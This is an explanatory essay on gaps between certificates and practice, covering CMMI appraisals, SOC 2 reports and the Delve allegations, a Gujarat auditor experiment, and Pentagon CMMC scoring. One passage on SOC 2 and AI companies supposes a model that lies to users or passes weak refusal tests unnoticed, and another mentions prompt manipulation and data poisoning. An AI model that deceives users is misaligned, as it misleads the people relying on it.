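If each assessor has a 0.2 probability of wrongly passing an unqualified firm, and assessors judge independently, the firm fails three times in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. It therefore has about a 49 percent chance of getting its certificate within three tries. On average it would need five tries, which at $100,000 each would cost $500,000. That is a lot for a small firm, but not for one bidding on contracts worth tens of millions.

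The effect on buyers is just as large. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and always pass. If every applicant gets one try, 17 percent of certified firms are unqualified. If every applicant gets up to three tries, that share nearly doubles to 33 percent, even though assessors are no more lenient.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A gap that worries one assessor will probably worry the next, which lowers the 49 percent, but two other factors raise it. A failed appraisal gives the firm a list of weaknesses, some of which it can cover with better paperwork. The firm can also ask around and start with an assessor who has a reputation for leniency, in which case one try may be enough.

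Skreta and Veldkamp analysed the same problem for credit ratings in 2009. In their model each agency gives an honest, unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the ratings investors see are too high because the issuer chooses which ones to show. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings inflation had appeared only recently. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute this to assets becoming more complex. Agencies tend to agree about simple bonds and disagree about complex ones, so issuers gain from choosing among ratings only when the assets are complex.

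If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the higher of their forecasts overshoots the truth by 0.56σ on average. With three agencies, the average overshoot is 0.85σ. The bias therefore grows with the number of opinions a seller can collect and with how much those opinions vary.

For CMMI, this suggests that shopping for an appraiser should help most at the highest levels, where appraisers had the most room to differ. Paulk and colleagues' 2001 survey describes continuing concern about the consistency of Level 4 and 5 assessments, and says that the CMM defined those levels less clearly than it could have. The pilot in which two teams largely agreed at Level 5 is only partly reassuring, because a firm can lose its level over a single goal, so even slight disagreement between appraisers gives it a reason to shop.

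### What Koch found in 2004

In the mid-1990s, an appraiser whom Koch's article calls Jane Smith visited a company that wanted to bid for Defense Department contracts. She could tell from the first discussions that it was at Level 1. An executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith walked out, but her colleague stayed, and the company got its rating. Another lead appraiser, Frank Koch (not the article's author), described Chinese consultancies that promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it.

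These are anecdotes, and the Software Engineering Institute acknowledged only one recent case of revoking an appraiser's licence for improperly awarding a level. But it could not know the true number, because it did not monitor what companies claimed.

Exaggeration was much easier to document than bribery. All the service companies that Koch interviewed presented their level as applying to the whole company, although appraisers had looked at only 10 to 30 percent of its projects. Four of the large outsourcing firms advertised "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining where the assessments had taken place. They argued that Level 3 and above requires a common process across the organisation, so the sampled projects should represent the rest. That might be reasonable in a stable company, but some Indian suppliers were adding 50 or 60 developers a week at the time. Ratings also had no expiry date,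 so a company could keep quoting a level even when most of its staff had joined after the appraisal.

A buyer had almost no way to check a supplier's claimed rating. The institute received a record of each assessment but would not say which companies had been assessed, and there was no public register. A company could use a lead appraiser from its own staff. Few buyers seem to have minded. The head of ICICI Infotech, an Indian supplier that claimed Level 5, told Koch that fewer than 10 percent of customers asked for proof.

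Presson, a practitioner who replied to the article within days, put most of the blame on those buyers. He called a flat demand for a level, made by people who don't know what it means, "a garbage requirement that has resulted in garbage results". In one of his examples, an offshore firm at Level 4 had more than 300 projects, each with its own guidelines as thick as a telephone directory. Level 4 is supposed to be about measuring a common process, and a firm that works in 300 different ways doesn't have one. Presson thought the firm's managers weren't dishonest, but had been made to do something they didn't understand and then told they had succeeded.

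### The Defense Department's review

The department that had paid for the model reached similar conclusions soon afterwards. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues) describes a workshop with industry in September 2005, a government review in the spring of 2006, and a request for data by the agency that manages defence contracts. The agency's data confirmed that suppliers' ratings did not match their programmes' performance.

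The review found suppliers working below the levels they had achieved in formal appraisals. Some did not use their appraised processes on new projects, or delayed doing so, and some stopped using them after winning the contract. This is a paper-practice gap, a difference between certified and actual practice. It also criticised the sampling of projects, the quality and training of some appraisers, and the lack of an agreed definition of high maturity. Some organisations at Levels 4 and 5 applied statistical control to a single small process, while others tried to apply it to everything.

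Schaeffer and colleagues give no counts, so their article can't show whether the gap affected a tenth of suppliers or most of them. They were also partly describing their own side's mistake. The department had no policy requiring any level, but many of its programmes required one in their requests for bids.

### The repairs in version 1.2

CMMI version 1.2, which became compulsory for new appraisals after August 2007, addressed most of these complaints. Ratings now expired after three years. The lead appraiser had to come from outside the organisation, although the rest of the team did not. The published statement about each appraisal had to name the projects and units covered and give the percentage sampled, and defence contractors who wanted credit for a rating had to post that statement on the public register. The Software Engineering Institute had to review and accept a result before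 the firm could announce it. Lead appraisers at Levels 4 and 5 had to confirm that the processes under statistical control mattered to the business, and the institute began certifying appraisers for this work. The department recommended that buyers look at the capability level for each practice area instead of the single overall number.

Two years later, top grades were far less common. Wilson, an engineering director at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, calculates that Level 5 fell from 29 percent of valid ratings in July 2005 to under 5.6 percent in November 2009. The repairs probably caused some of this fall. The expiry rule certainly changed behaviour. Young's monthly figures show 131 appraisals in August 2007, the last month before old ratings began to lapse, and 67 in September.

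But the number of Level 5 ratings was slightly higher in 2009 than in 2005. Their share fell because so many other firms had joined at lower levels. In 2007 the Chinese government announced a stipend for firms that reached Level 3, and China's listed appraisals went from 35 to 835. The United States had no stipend, but its total appraisals also rose, from 116 to 624, while the share at Levels 4 and 5 dropped from 28.3 to 7.0 percent. Those figures imply that the number of highly rated American units rose from roughly 33 to 44.

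The closer checks on Levels 4 and 5 more plausibly made a difference. In 2008 the Software Engineering Institute began auditing all appraisals at these levels, but it did not publish its criteria until December. Wilson reports that some companies settled for Level 3 until they could predict that paying for a higher-level appraisal would get them the result they wanted. The share of new appraisals at the top two levels fell from 11 percent to 6.5 and then 5.1 percent over successive years, although the boom at Level 3 must account for part of the decline. Wilson's data are consistent both with weak firms fearing the audit and with strong firms refusing to pay for a test with unknown rules.

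Disclosure made it possible for outsiders to study the assessments. In 2004 Koch could not find out who had been assessed. By 2009 Wilson could download the register and invite the audience to analyze it themselves, and Campo (2012) used it to study sampling and unit size. But disclosure did not stop firms from submitting ever smaller units for assessment, and it did not always produce clear descriptions of those units. The 2005 presentation from Carnegie Mellon had already reported "new and creative ways to be vague" about the unit in an earlier version of the disclosure statements.

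The independence rule was the weakest of the repairs because the firm still selects and pays the outside appraiser, an arrangement Presson had told buyers to ask about. Economists have since tested the effect of such arrangements by changing how auditors are paid. Problems with evidence have also continued under outside appraisers. CMMI Institute's undated notice *Data Sufficiency* reports several instances in which appraisers received documents that did not belong to the organisation under appraisal. An appraiser who knowingly accepts such material can lose certification. These cases suggest that the institute's reviews catch some problems, but outsiders cannot tell what share.

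Capability profiles would have done the most to remove the threshold, since a buyer who reads a profile has no single level that suppliers must reach. Buyers don't appear to have switched to them. With the three-year limit still in force, the share of appraisals at the top two levels rose from about 10 percent in 2017 to 24 or 25 percent in 2025, and nearly all the rest were at Level 3.

### Resetting the scale

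The European Union dealt with crowded grades differently, by resetting the scale. Its energy labels for household appliances originally ran from A to G, and as products improved, regulators added A+, A++ and A+++. Eventually most models in some categories were rated A or higher. In March 2021 the EU dropped the plus grades and moved fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions to a stricter A to G scale. A fridge previously rated A+++ could now be rated B, even though its electricity use had not changed.

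The 2017 regulation behind the change also covers future rescaling. Class A is supposed to be empty when a new scale starts, and hard enough to reach that most models will need at least ten years to get there. The European Commission must review the scale again when it estimates that 30 percent of units sold are in class A, or 50 percent in A and B combined, provided that further technical progress is likely.

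CMMI would not trigger this rule, because only 24 percent of its appraisals are at Level 5 and adding Level 4 barely changes the figure. Its appraisals cluster at Level 3, which many buyers require, so a stricter Level 5 would not reduce the crowding. Stricter requirements for Level 3 would separate the firms there, at least until they caught up or buyers lowered their demands.

A reset also depends on sound measurement. A fridge's label is based on its electricity use in a standard test, so grades rose largely because fridges improved, and a stricter scale restored the differences between them. If CMMI levels rose because firms picked convenient units, withdrew before failing or found a generous appraiser, firms could do the same on a new scale. A reset would at least be easier to carry out because CMMI ratings expire after three years, so all the old ones would be gone within that time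 unless a lighter review extended them.

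## SOC 2 reports and checkbox compliance

A SOC 2 report has no levels, so a seller can't win business by reaching a higher one. The seller just needs a report, because large customers often refuse to sign a contract without one. Companies are therefore under commercial pressure to get the report quickly and cheaply.

### How managers and accountants produce a report

The company's management first describes the system the report will cover: the software, staff, procedures and data behind a particular service. It also states what the company has promised its customers and chooses which of the five categories to cover, though security is compulsory in practice. Management then lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is fair and that the controls are good enough for the company to keep those promises.

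An accountant from a licensed firm tests this claim against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The current set has 33 criteria for security and 28 for the other four categories. They describe results and mostly leave the means to the company. Under one criterion, for instance, a company should grant and remove access to data according to people's roles. A start-up with ten staff could do this with a spreadsheet, while a bank would need specialised software. Each criterion comes with "points of focus" that a company may want to consider, but it doesn't have to address them all.

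SOC 2 lets management write the controls that the accountant tests. This allows very different firms to use the same criteria, but it makes their reports hard to compare. It also gives a cautious manager a reason to promise little. For example, a company that keeps missing its quarterly access review can rewrite the control to require only a yearly one. The accountant then has to judge whether a yearly review is enough, and reasonable accountants could disagree.

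A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A company could get a clean report in March for a quarterly review that it set up in February and has never carried out. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. This is much stronger evidence, though it still depends on samples. Suppose a company skips a required approval for 5 percent of its software changes. If the accountant examines 25 changes picked at random, there is a 28 percent chance that all 25 have the approval.

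### What buyers miss when they see only a badge

A Type 2 report lists the controls along with the accountant's tests and their results. A failed test appears as an exception, for example if the company took weeks to close the accounts of 3 out of 25 people who had left. Exceptions don't automatically change the accountant's opinion, because another control may cover the same risk. A buyer can therefore find worrying exceptions at the back of a report that opens with a clean opinion.

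If control failures are serious but limited to certain areas, the accountant gives a qualified opinion, which means the controls were effective except in the respects described. If the failures are serious and widespread, the accountant gives an adverse opinion. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. A company with a qualified opinion can still truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report.

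The report may also leave out much of what the customer is buying. Most online services run on servers rented from a larger cloud provider, and management can exclude that subcontractor from the examination. The report then describes what the subcontractor does and which controls it should have, but the accountant doesn't test those controls. A buyer has to ask for the subcontractor's own report. If a company sells a product built on another developer's AI model, the excluded subcontractor may be the firm that runs the model.

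A SOC 2 badge on a company's website doesn't show the report's type, period or scope, or the auditor's opinion. Companies usually share the full report only with customers and prospects who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public can't check these details.

### One control, from its purpose to a screenshot

Employees collect permissions as they change roles. An engineer who moves from payments to marketing may still be able to open the customer database a year later, and so could anyone who steals the engineer's password. Companies run quarterly access reviews to catch this. The manager responsible for the database gets a full list of accounts, compares it with the current staff list, decides whether each person still needs access, and has the unneeded accounts removed. Someone then checks that those accounts are gone.

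The auditor didn't watch the manager review the accounts, so they need evidence of the work. A good file contains the original list, proof that it was complete, the manager's decision on each account and a record of the removals. A thin file contains a screenshot of a spreadsheet with a date at the top and "approved" in every row. The screenshot would look the same whether the manager spent three hours on the list or thirty seconds. If the auditor accepts it, the manager has little reason to spend three hours next time. The company has produced the evidence the auditor asked for, but the engineer in marketing can still open the customer database. Checkbox compliance means producing such evidence without achieving the purpose of the requirement.

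Sampling makes this harder to detect. Auditors commonly test two of a year's four quarterly reviews. If the company skipped one, a random sample of two will include it only half the time.

A more demanding accountant could check whether people who left during the year still have working accounts, or ask the manager why a particular person needs administrator rights. The report lists the tests the accountant performed, so buyers have good reason to read that list. A company could also test its reviews by planting an unjustified account and seeing whether the manager removes it, much as some motor vehicle departments test their emissions inspectors.

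### The allegations against Delve

Assembling evidence for every control used to take months of spreadsheets and emails. Compliance-automation software connects to a company's cloud accounts and staff records, supplies template policies, shows which evidence is missing and gives the auditor a login. Done well, this produces better evidence than a screenshot. The software can compare every account with the staff list every day, so it can find a departed employee's account that an auditor's sample might miss. It is less useful for judging whether an engineer in marketing has a good reason to read the database.

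Two MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, dropped out in 2023 to found Delve, which promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days. The firm went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million. In December 2025, customers' confidential audit reports leaked through an online spreadsheet, and an anonymous emailer told several hundred customers that the reports were fraudulent.

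In March 2026 someone at one of those customers published *Delve* under the name DeepDelver (2026), accusing the company of faking compliance. The investigation claimed that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and that all 259 Type 2 reports recorded no security incident. Captain Compliance, another vendor, repeats these figures in its blog post *The Delve Scandal*. DeepDelver also claimed that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the allegations that conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence for access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing.

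DeepDelver also describes being a Delve customer. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once DeepDelver's company seriously considered a competitor, and the package included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack). Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never happened, although the public "trust page" that Delve generated for the company listed one. The page was completely filled in before the company had done any compliance work.

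The platform came with ready-made board minutes, ten default risks and policies for security measures the company didn't have. One policy described software that managed staff laptops, when the actual process was to screenshot each laptop's firewall settings. The platform's AI assistant told the writer more than half the time that the evidence was insufficient. DeepDelver's company adopted the policies anyway, knowing they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. This admission makes the account more believable and shows that the customer also preferred a quick report to an accurate one.

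Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it doesn't issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions.

| Point in dispute | DeepDelver | Delve | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical reports | Delve generated them from a template, conclusions included | Standard controls lead to similar wording | When somebody wrote the test results, and on what evidence |
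| Ready-made minutes and forms | Fake evidence | Templates that customers have to review and edit | How many customers changed them, and whether the meetings took place |
| The auditors' work | Auditors signed whatever Delve prepared | Auditors tested the controls independently | The auditors' working papers |
| The audit firms | Indian certification mills with US shell companies | Established, accredited firms | Licensing and peer-review records |

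Delve is right that similar wording alone proves little, since many companies use the same standard controls. The absence of incidents is suspicious but not conclusive. If each company had a 2 percent chance of a reportable incident, the chance of 259 reports without one would be about 0.5 percent; if each had a 1 percent chance, it would be about 7 percent. Companies have to disclose only significant incidents, and many of these customers were probably small firms with short reporting periods, so a rate that low is possible.

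The most serious claim is that conclusions were written in advance. By Delve's own account, customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls. A draft can properly include the description of the system, which is management's responsibility, but not the results of tests that nobody has carried out. The working papers would show whether the drafts included such results, but they aren't public.

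In a later, more conciliatory statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted all automation involved in the audit process. But Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and called the posts a mixture of fabricated claims and data taken out of context. He identified the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own audit tracker, and its records could be accurate even if the attacker had bad motives.

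Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to rival platforms. DeepDelver had claimed that more than 99 percent of Delve's recent clients used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate. No court, regulator or licensing board appears to have published a finding on the case.

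Both sides agree that there was a leak, that Delve supplied ready-made documents, and that the reports shared much of their wording. It remains an allegation that auditors approved reports without testing anything. If they did, Patrick McKenzie argues in Complex Systems' *Delve into compliance theatre*, selling those reports was fraud, not the harmless rule-breaking that start-ups like to celebrate.

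A worthless report wouldn't prove that a Delve customer's security was bad. Scape, one of those customers, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a buyer who had relied on the report would have to check again.

### Why the chain of trust didn't catch it

A leak and an angry customer made the accusations public. If they are true, hundreds of reports had reached customers before anyone publicly raised concerns.

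The company under examination pays for the report and wants it to be clean. This is true of most audits, and experiments in other fields show that who pays the auditor can change what the auditor reports. When a company uses compliance software, the software vendor also has an interest in the result. Delve, which claimed more than 1,700 customers, let them bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. An accounting firm that displeases a platform could lose a large share of its business, rather than one client's fee.

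Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance* argues that software platforms should not choose the auditor, and that auditors should form conclusions only after testing. This is good advice, although Boulay benefits from it, since it is an accounting firm that sells SOC 2 audits and advertises its independence from such platforms.

The software also determines much of what the auditor sees. An auditor who works only from the platform's dashboard may never ask for the original staff list or talk to the manager who approved it. If the minutes of a board meeting came from a template, the auditor needs other evidence that the meeting took place.

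This was hard for buyers to notice. Many only want a report for their files, just as few of the CMMI buyers in Koch's article asked for proof of a level. Even a careful buyer might have found nothing odd, because each buyer sees only its own suppliers' reports, and nobody can tell that 493 reports are nearly identical by reading one of them. Outsiders could look for patterns like this in the public register of CMMI appraisals. SOC 2 reports are confidential, which protects details an attacker could use but also makes it harder to spot a careless auditor.

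### What the accounting profession does about bad auditors

Only licensed accounting firms may issue SOC 2 reports, and US state boards of accountancy can revoke a firm's licence. The accountant must be independent of the client in fact and in appearance, and may not take over management's responsibilities or act as the client's advocate. In a peer review every three years, another accounting firm examines the firm's quality controls and inspects the files of selected engagements.

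These safeguards give an accountant much more to lose than an unlicensed consultant. But they work slowly. A new firm normally has about 18 months before its first peer review, which is long enough to sign hundreds of reports. The firm also chooses and pays its reviewer, so peer review has the same weakness as the audits it checks. The rules also don't cover software vendors. A state board could discipline an auditor who signed conclusions that a vendor's platform had written, but the vendor would have no licence to revoke.

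*AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AICPA was considering how technology and private-equity ownership affect its independence rules. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees US auditors of public companies, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology firms. These firms know how auditors use their products, but those that refer clients to auditors also have an interest in keeping the rules loose.

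### The AICPA's proposed criteria

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria. It would combine overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements where the AICPA sees gaps (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft also adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Others cover prompt manipulation, in which someone words an input to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data.

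These additions would give auditors a reason to ask about AI, and a company that uses AI heavily would find the questions hard to ignore. But under the current rules, a point of focus isn't a requirement. Unless that changes, a company could decide that data poisoning doesn't apply to it, and its auditor could accept the decision and give a clean opinion.

The AICPA is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A Type 2 report covering the whole of 2028 would reach buyers in 2029.

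A second proposal, in November, would update the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This could matter as much as the first, because a buyer can't tell what the accountant tested without a clear description. The October changes that Umesh describes would not alter who chooses and pays the auditor. The AICPA has also joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a separate AI certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

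### What a report shows about an AI company's models

None of the current SOC 2 criteria are specific to AI, so a clean Type 2 report for an AI company is evidence about ordinary security. It may show that the company restricts who can read customers' conversations, approves changes to its software and responds to incidents. A business that plans to send confidential documents to a chatbot has good reason to want that evidence.

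A SOC 2 report is weaker evidence that nobody can steal an AI company's most advanced models. The examination covers the system that management describes, which might include only the service that customers use and not the computers on which the company trains its next model.

Of the SOC 2 categories, processing integrity sounds the most relevant to a model's behaviour. It covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The category is optional, and the accountant judges it against the company's own objectives. If a company promises only to deliver each customer's request to the model and return the answer intact, its controls can meet that objective, and the accountant could find no exceptions, even if the model gives wrong answers or lies to users.

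A company could include a control on how its models behave. For example, it could require staff to test before each release whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and require a manager to approve the results. The accountant would check that the tests ran and that the manager signed. This would make the tests harder to skip when a release is running late. But the company would choose the tests and the pass mark. If the pass mark were 50 percent, a model that refused only 60 percent of the dangerous requests would pass, and the accountant would have no exception to record.

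## Measured gaps between certificates and practice

Nobody has publicly re-tested the controls of Delve's customers, so the gap between their SOC 2 reports and their actual security is unknown. To measure it, someone with no stake in the first result would have to repeat the check. This seldom happens because it is expensive and can embarrass whoever signed the original. The best evidence of such gaps comes from a pollution experiment in India and from the US Defense Department's checks on its suppliers.

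### Auditing the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as a company does with its SOC 2 accountant. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when factories no longer choose or pay their auditors.

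The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. A random 240 formed the control group and carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Technical staff then revisited a random sample of these plants to repeat the readings (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Staff re-measured emissions at control plants too, to find out how inaccurate the ordinary audits were.

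Auditors in the control group reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the back-checks put the share at 59 percent. If auditors never failed a plant that was within the limit, then 52 of every 93 plants that passed, more than half, were over it.

Across all pollutants in the study, 29 percent of control readings were false passes, where the auditor reported a level within the limit but the back-check showed it was above. False passes were 80 percent rarer under the new arrangements, at about 6 percent of readings.

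Duflo and colleagues found the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. A factory's emissions change from day to day, which explains some disagreement between two readings, but random variation would scatter the readings on both sides of the limit. Auditors who worked in the treatment and control groups at the same time reported more accurate readings for factories in the treatment group, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors.

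The plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd in a normal distribution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. The drop in pollution matters for other schemes because more accurate certificates could easily have left practice unchanged.

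It is harder to tell which part of the treatment caused the effect. An auditor gains from a false pass if the benefit of pleasing the client, g, is greater than the chance of being caught, q, times the resulting loss, L. Random assignment and central payment lower g, back-checks raise q, and accuracy pay raises L. Every treatment plant got the first three measures together, so the experiment can't show whether any one of them would have been enough. Accuracy pay started a year later, so comparing the two years gives some indication of its effect, but auditors were also getting used to the back-checks during that time.

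### A certificate for defence suppliers

The US Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive designs or plans on their own computers. Since 2017, suppliers that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive government information) have had to follow security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For eight years the department relied mostly on suppliers' own claims that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

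The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check its suppliers' cybersecurity. Suppliers complained that it was complicated and expensive, and a simpler version with three levels followed in 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the levels.

| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who checks |
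|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier, every three years |
| 2, certified | The same, if it is defence-related | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

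Despite its name, the scheme sets levels by the information a contract involves, not by a firm's maturity. A very well-run firm that handles nothing sensitive therefore needs only Level 1. The two versions of Level 2 have the same requirements but differ in who checks them, so moving from one to the other raises only the level of assurance.

A supplier assessed against the 110 requirements starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, down to a minimum of −203. Partial work earns almost no credit, according to slides by the department's assessors, DIBCAC (2020). The department also records its confidence in each score. Confidence is low if the supplier scored itself and medium if government assessors reviewed its security plan and interviewed its staff, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new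 assessment center*. It is high only if the assessors see the safeguards working.

### Scores before and after a second look

Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions* reports that government assessors examined some 300 suppliers between 2019 and about 2022 and found only 25 percent compliant with all 110 requirements. John Ellis, an official at the agency that manages defence contracts, compared this result with the scores in the defence department's database, which included about 20,000 companies by then. He said that an awful lot of those scores were "very, very, very high".

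This wasn't a firm-by-firm comparison. A supplier that missed one minor requirement fell into the other 75 percent even if it had honestly reported a score of 109. The 300 also may not have been typical. But Ellis worried that companies weren't doing what they said and that government buyers were relying on the scores.

The department's inspector general found similar problems in much smaller samples. A 2019 audit of nine contractors' systems found that some contractors had failed to scan their networks for vulnerabilities or to deal with serious ones, according to PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement*. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, as CSIS notes. If violations were as common as Ellis's figures imply, ten randomly chosen contractors would all fail about 6 percent of the time, so research contractors may have been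 worse than average.

Contractors are also becoming less confident in their own scores. The consulting firm CyberSheath surveyed 302 contractors for a report that Cybersecurity Dive covered in August 2026. The average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, but from 2024 to 2026 the share of contractors highly confident in their score's accuracy fell from 94 to 65 percent. This drop could be a good sign if contractors have started to check more carefully before they answer.

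The average of −25 is hard to reconcile with the very high scores that Ellis saw in the official database at about the same time. The two groups of suppliers may differ, or some suppliers may have been more candid when answering a survey than when reporting to their biggest customer. Sixty-three percent of the contractors that went through an outside review passed on the first try. They had presumably waited until they felt ready, so the rate for all suppliers would probably be lower.

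### What a false score costs

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Justice Department has used the law against suppliers that billed for work but lacked the security their contracts required.

LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024, DefenseScoop (2026) reports, a loss of 280 of the 313 points a supplier can lose. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the Department of Justice's allegations. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, the case came from the government's own assessment, not a whistleblower. Some safeguards could have lapsed between the two scores, but the department alleges that the failures began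 in May 2021, five months before the perfect score.

MORSECORP, in Massachusetts, scored itself 104 in 2021. The next year, an auditor it had hired scored it −142 and found it was failing 78 percent of the requirements, according to The Record. The company took nearly a year to correct its official score, and did so only after receiving a subpoena. It settled for $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and acknowledged its failures. This is the clearer of the two cases because the company already had the auditor's result when it received the subpoena.

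Swiss Automation, a machining company, paid about $420,000 in December 2025 over its protection of technical drawings, according to the lawyer Tirzah Lollar. Honeywell settled for $2 million, though Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* stresses that the settlement resolved only allegations, with no finding of liability.

Prosecutors choose the worst cases, so these gaps are weak evidence about the typical supplier. The settlements also may not deter others. If the government examines 300 of 20,000 suppliers over several years, each has a 1.5 percent chance of a visit. Even a settlement as large as MORSECORP's would then cost a dishonest supplier $69,000 on average, less than the roughly $102,000 the department estimates a small company would spend on its first outside assessment and related paperwork. Whistleblowers, legal fees and lost contracts all make lying riskier, but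 a supplier that considered only the odds of a government visit might well take the risk.

### The pause in outside assessment

The department planned to move from self-assessment to outside checks in stages. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and let suppliers assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many of them to hire an accredited firm. Level 3 reviews would have followed in 2027, and full coverage in 2028.

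On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, suspended Phase II and all later stages, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs" (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). It told contracting officers to remove third-party Level 2 and government-assessed Level 3 requirements from current solicitations and contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Self-assessments and some government assessments continue.

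The department is therefore relying mainly on the kind of score it rates as low confidence under its own method. A self-assessed score of 88 is enough for "conditional" Level 2 status, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. One simple test would be to look for a cluster of scores at or just above 88, like the cluster of readings just below the pollution limit in Gujarat.

Some of the complaints about cost are evidence of a gap between the security that contracts require and what suppliers have in place. The Small Business Administration estimates that total costs can reach $594,000, but the department estimates $102,000 by assuming that a supplier already has the required safeguards. CSIS considers this assumption reasonable because contracts have required those safeguards since 2017. A supplier that now has to buy new login tools and encryption may be paying for security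 it was already supposed to have. Some small firms complain, with more justification, that larger contractors impose Level 2 on them even when their work involves no controlled information.

Assessor capacity was also a problem. By December 2025 there were only 92 authorised assessor firms, and GAO found that the department hadn't worked out what to do if they couldn't meet demand. The firms' quality was uncertain too. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (January 2025) recommended a quality check to ensure that firms met every requirement before the department authorised them.

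Experience with another kind of private audit suggests that this concern was reasonable. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) re-examined 16 audits of contractors' costs by private firms and found that 11 did not meet government auditing standards. The office focused on audits that covered large sums and in which the firms had questioned little of the cost, so the failure rate across all such audits may be much lower.

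The review of CMMC drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the scheme to rely less on point-in-time assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The options include clearer guidance for assessors and a narrower restart of Phase II. None had official approval at the end of that month, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

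### Certified, then breached

Shops that take payment cards have to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Within about three months, attackers used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get in and take the details of some 40 million cards.

The card industry's standard reply to such cases is that the company must have fallen out of compliance after its assessment. In 2009 Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said that investigators had yet to find a company that was compliant when it was breached.

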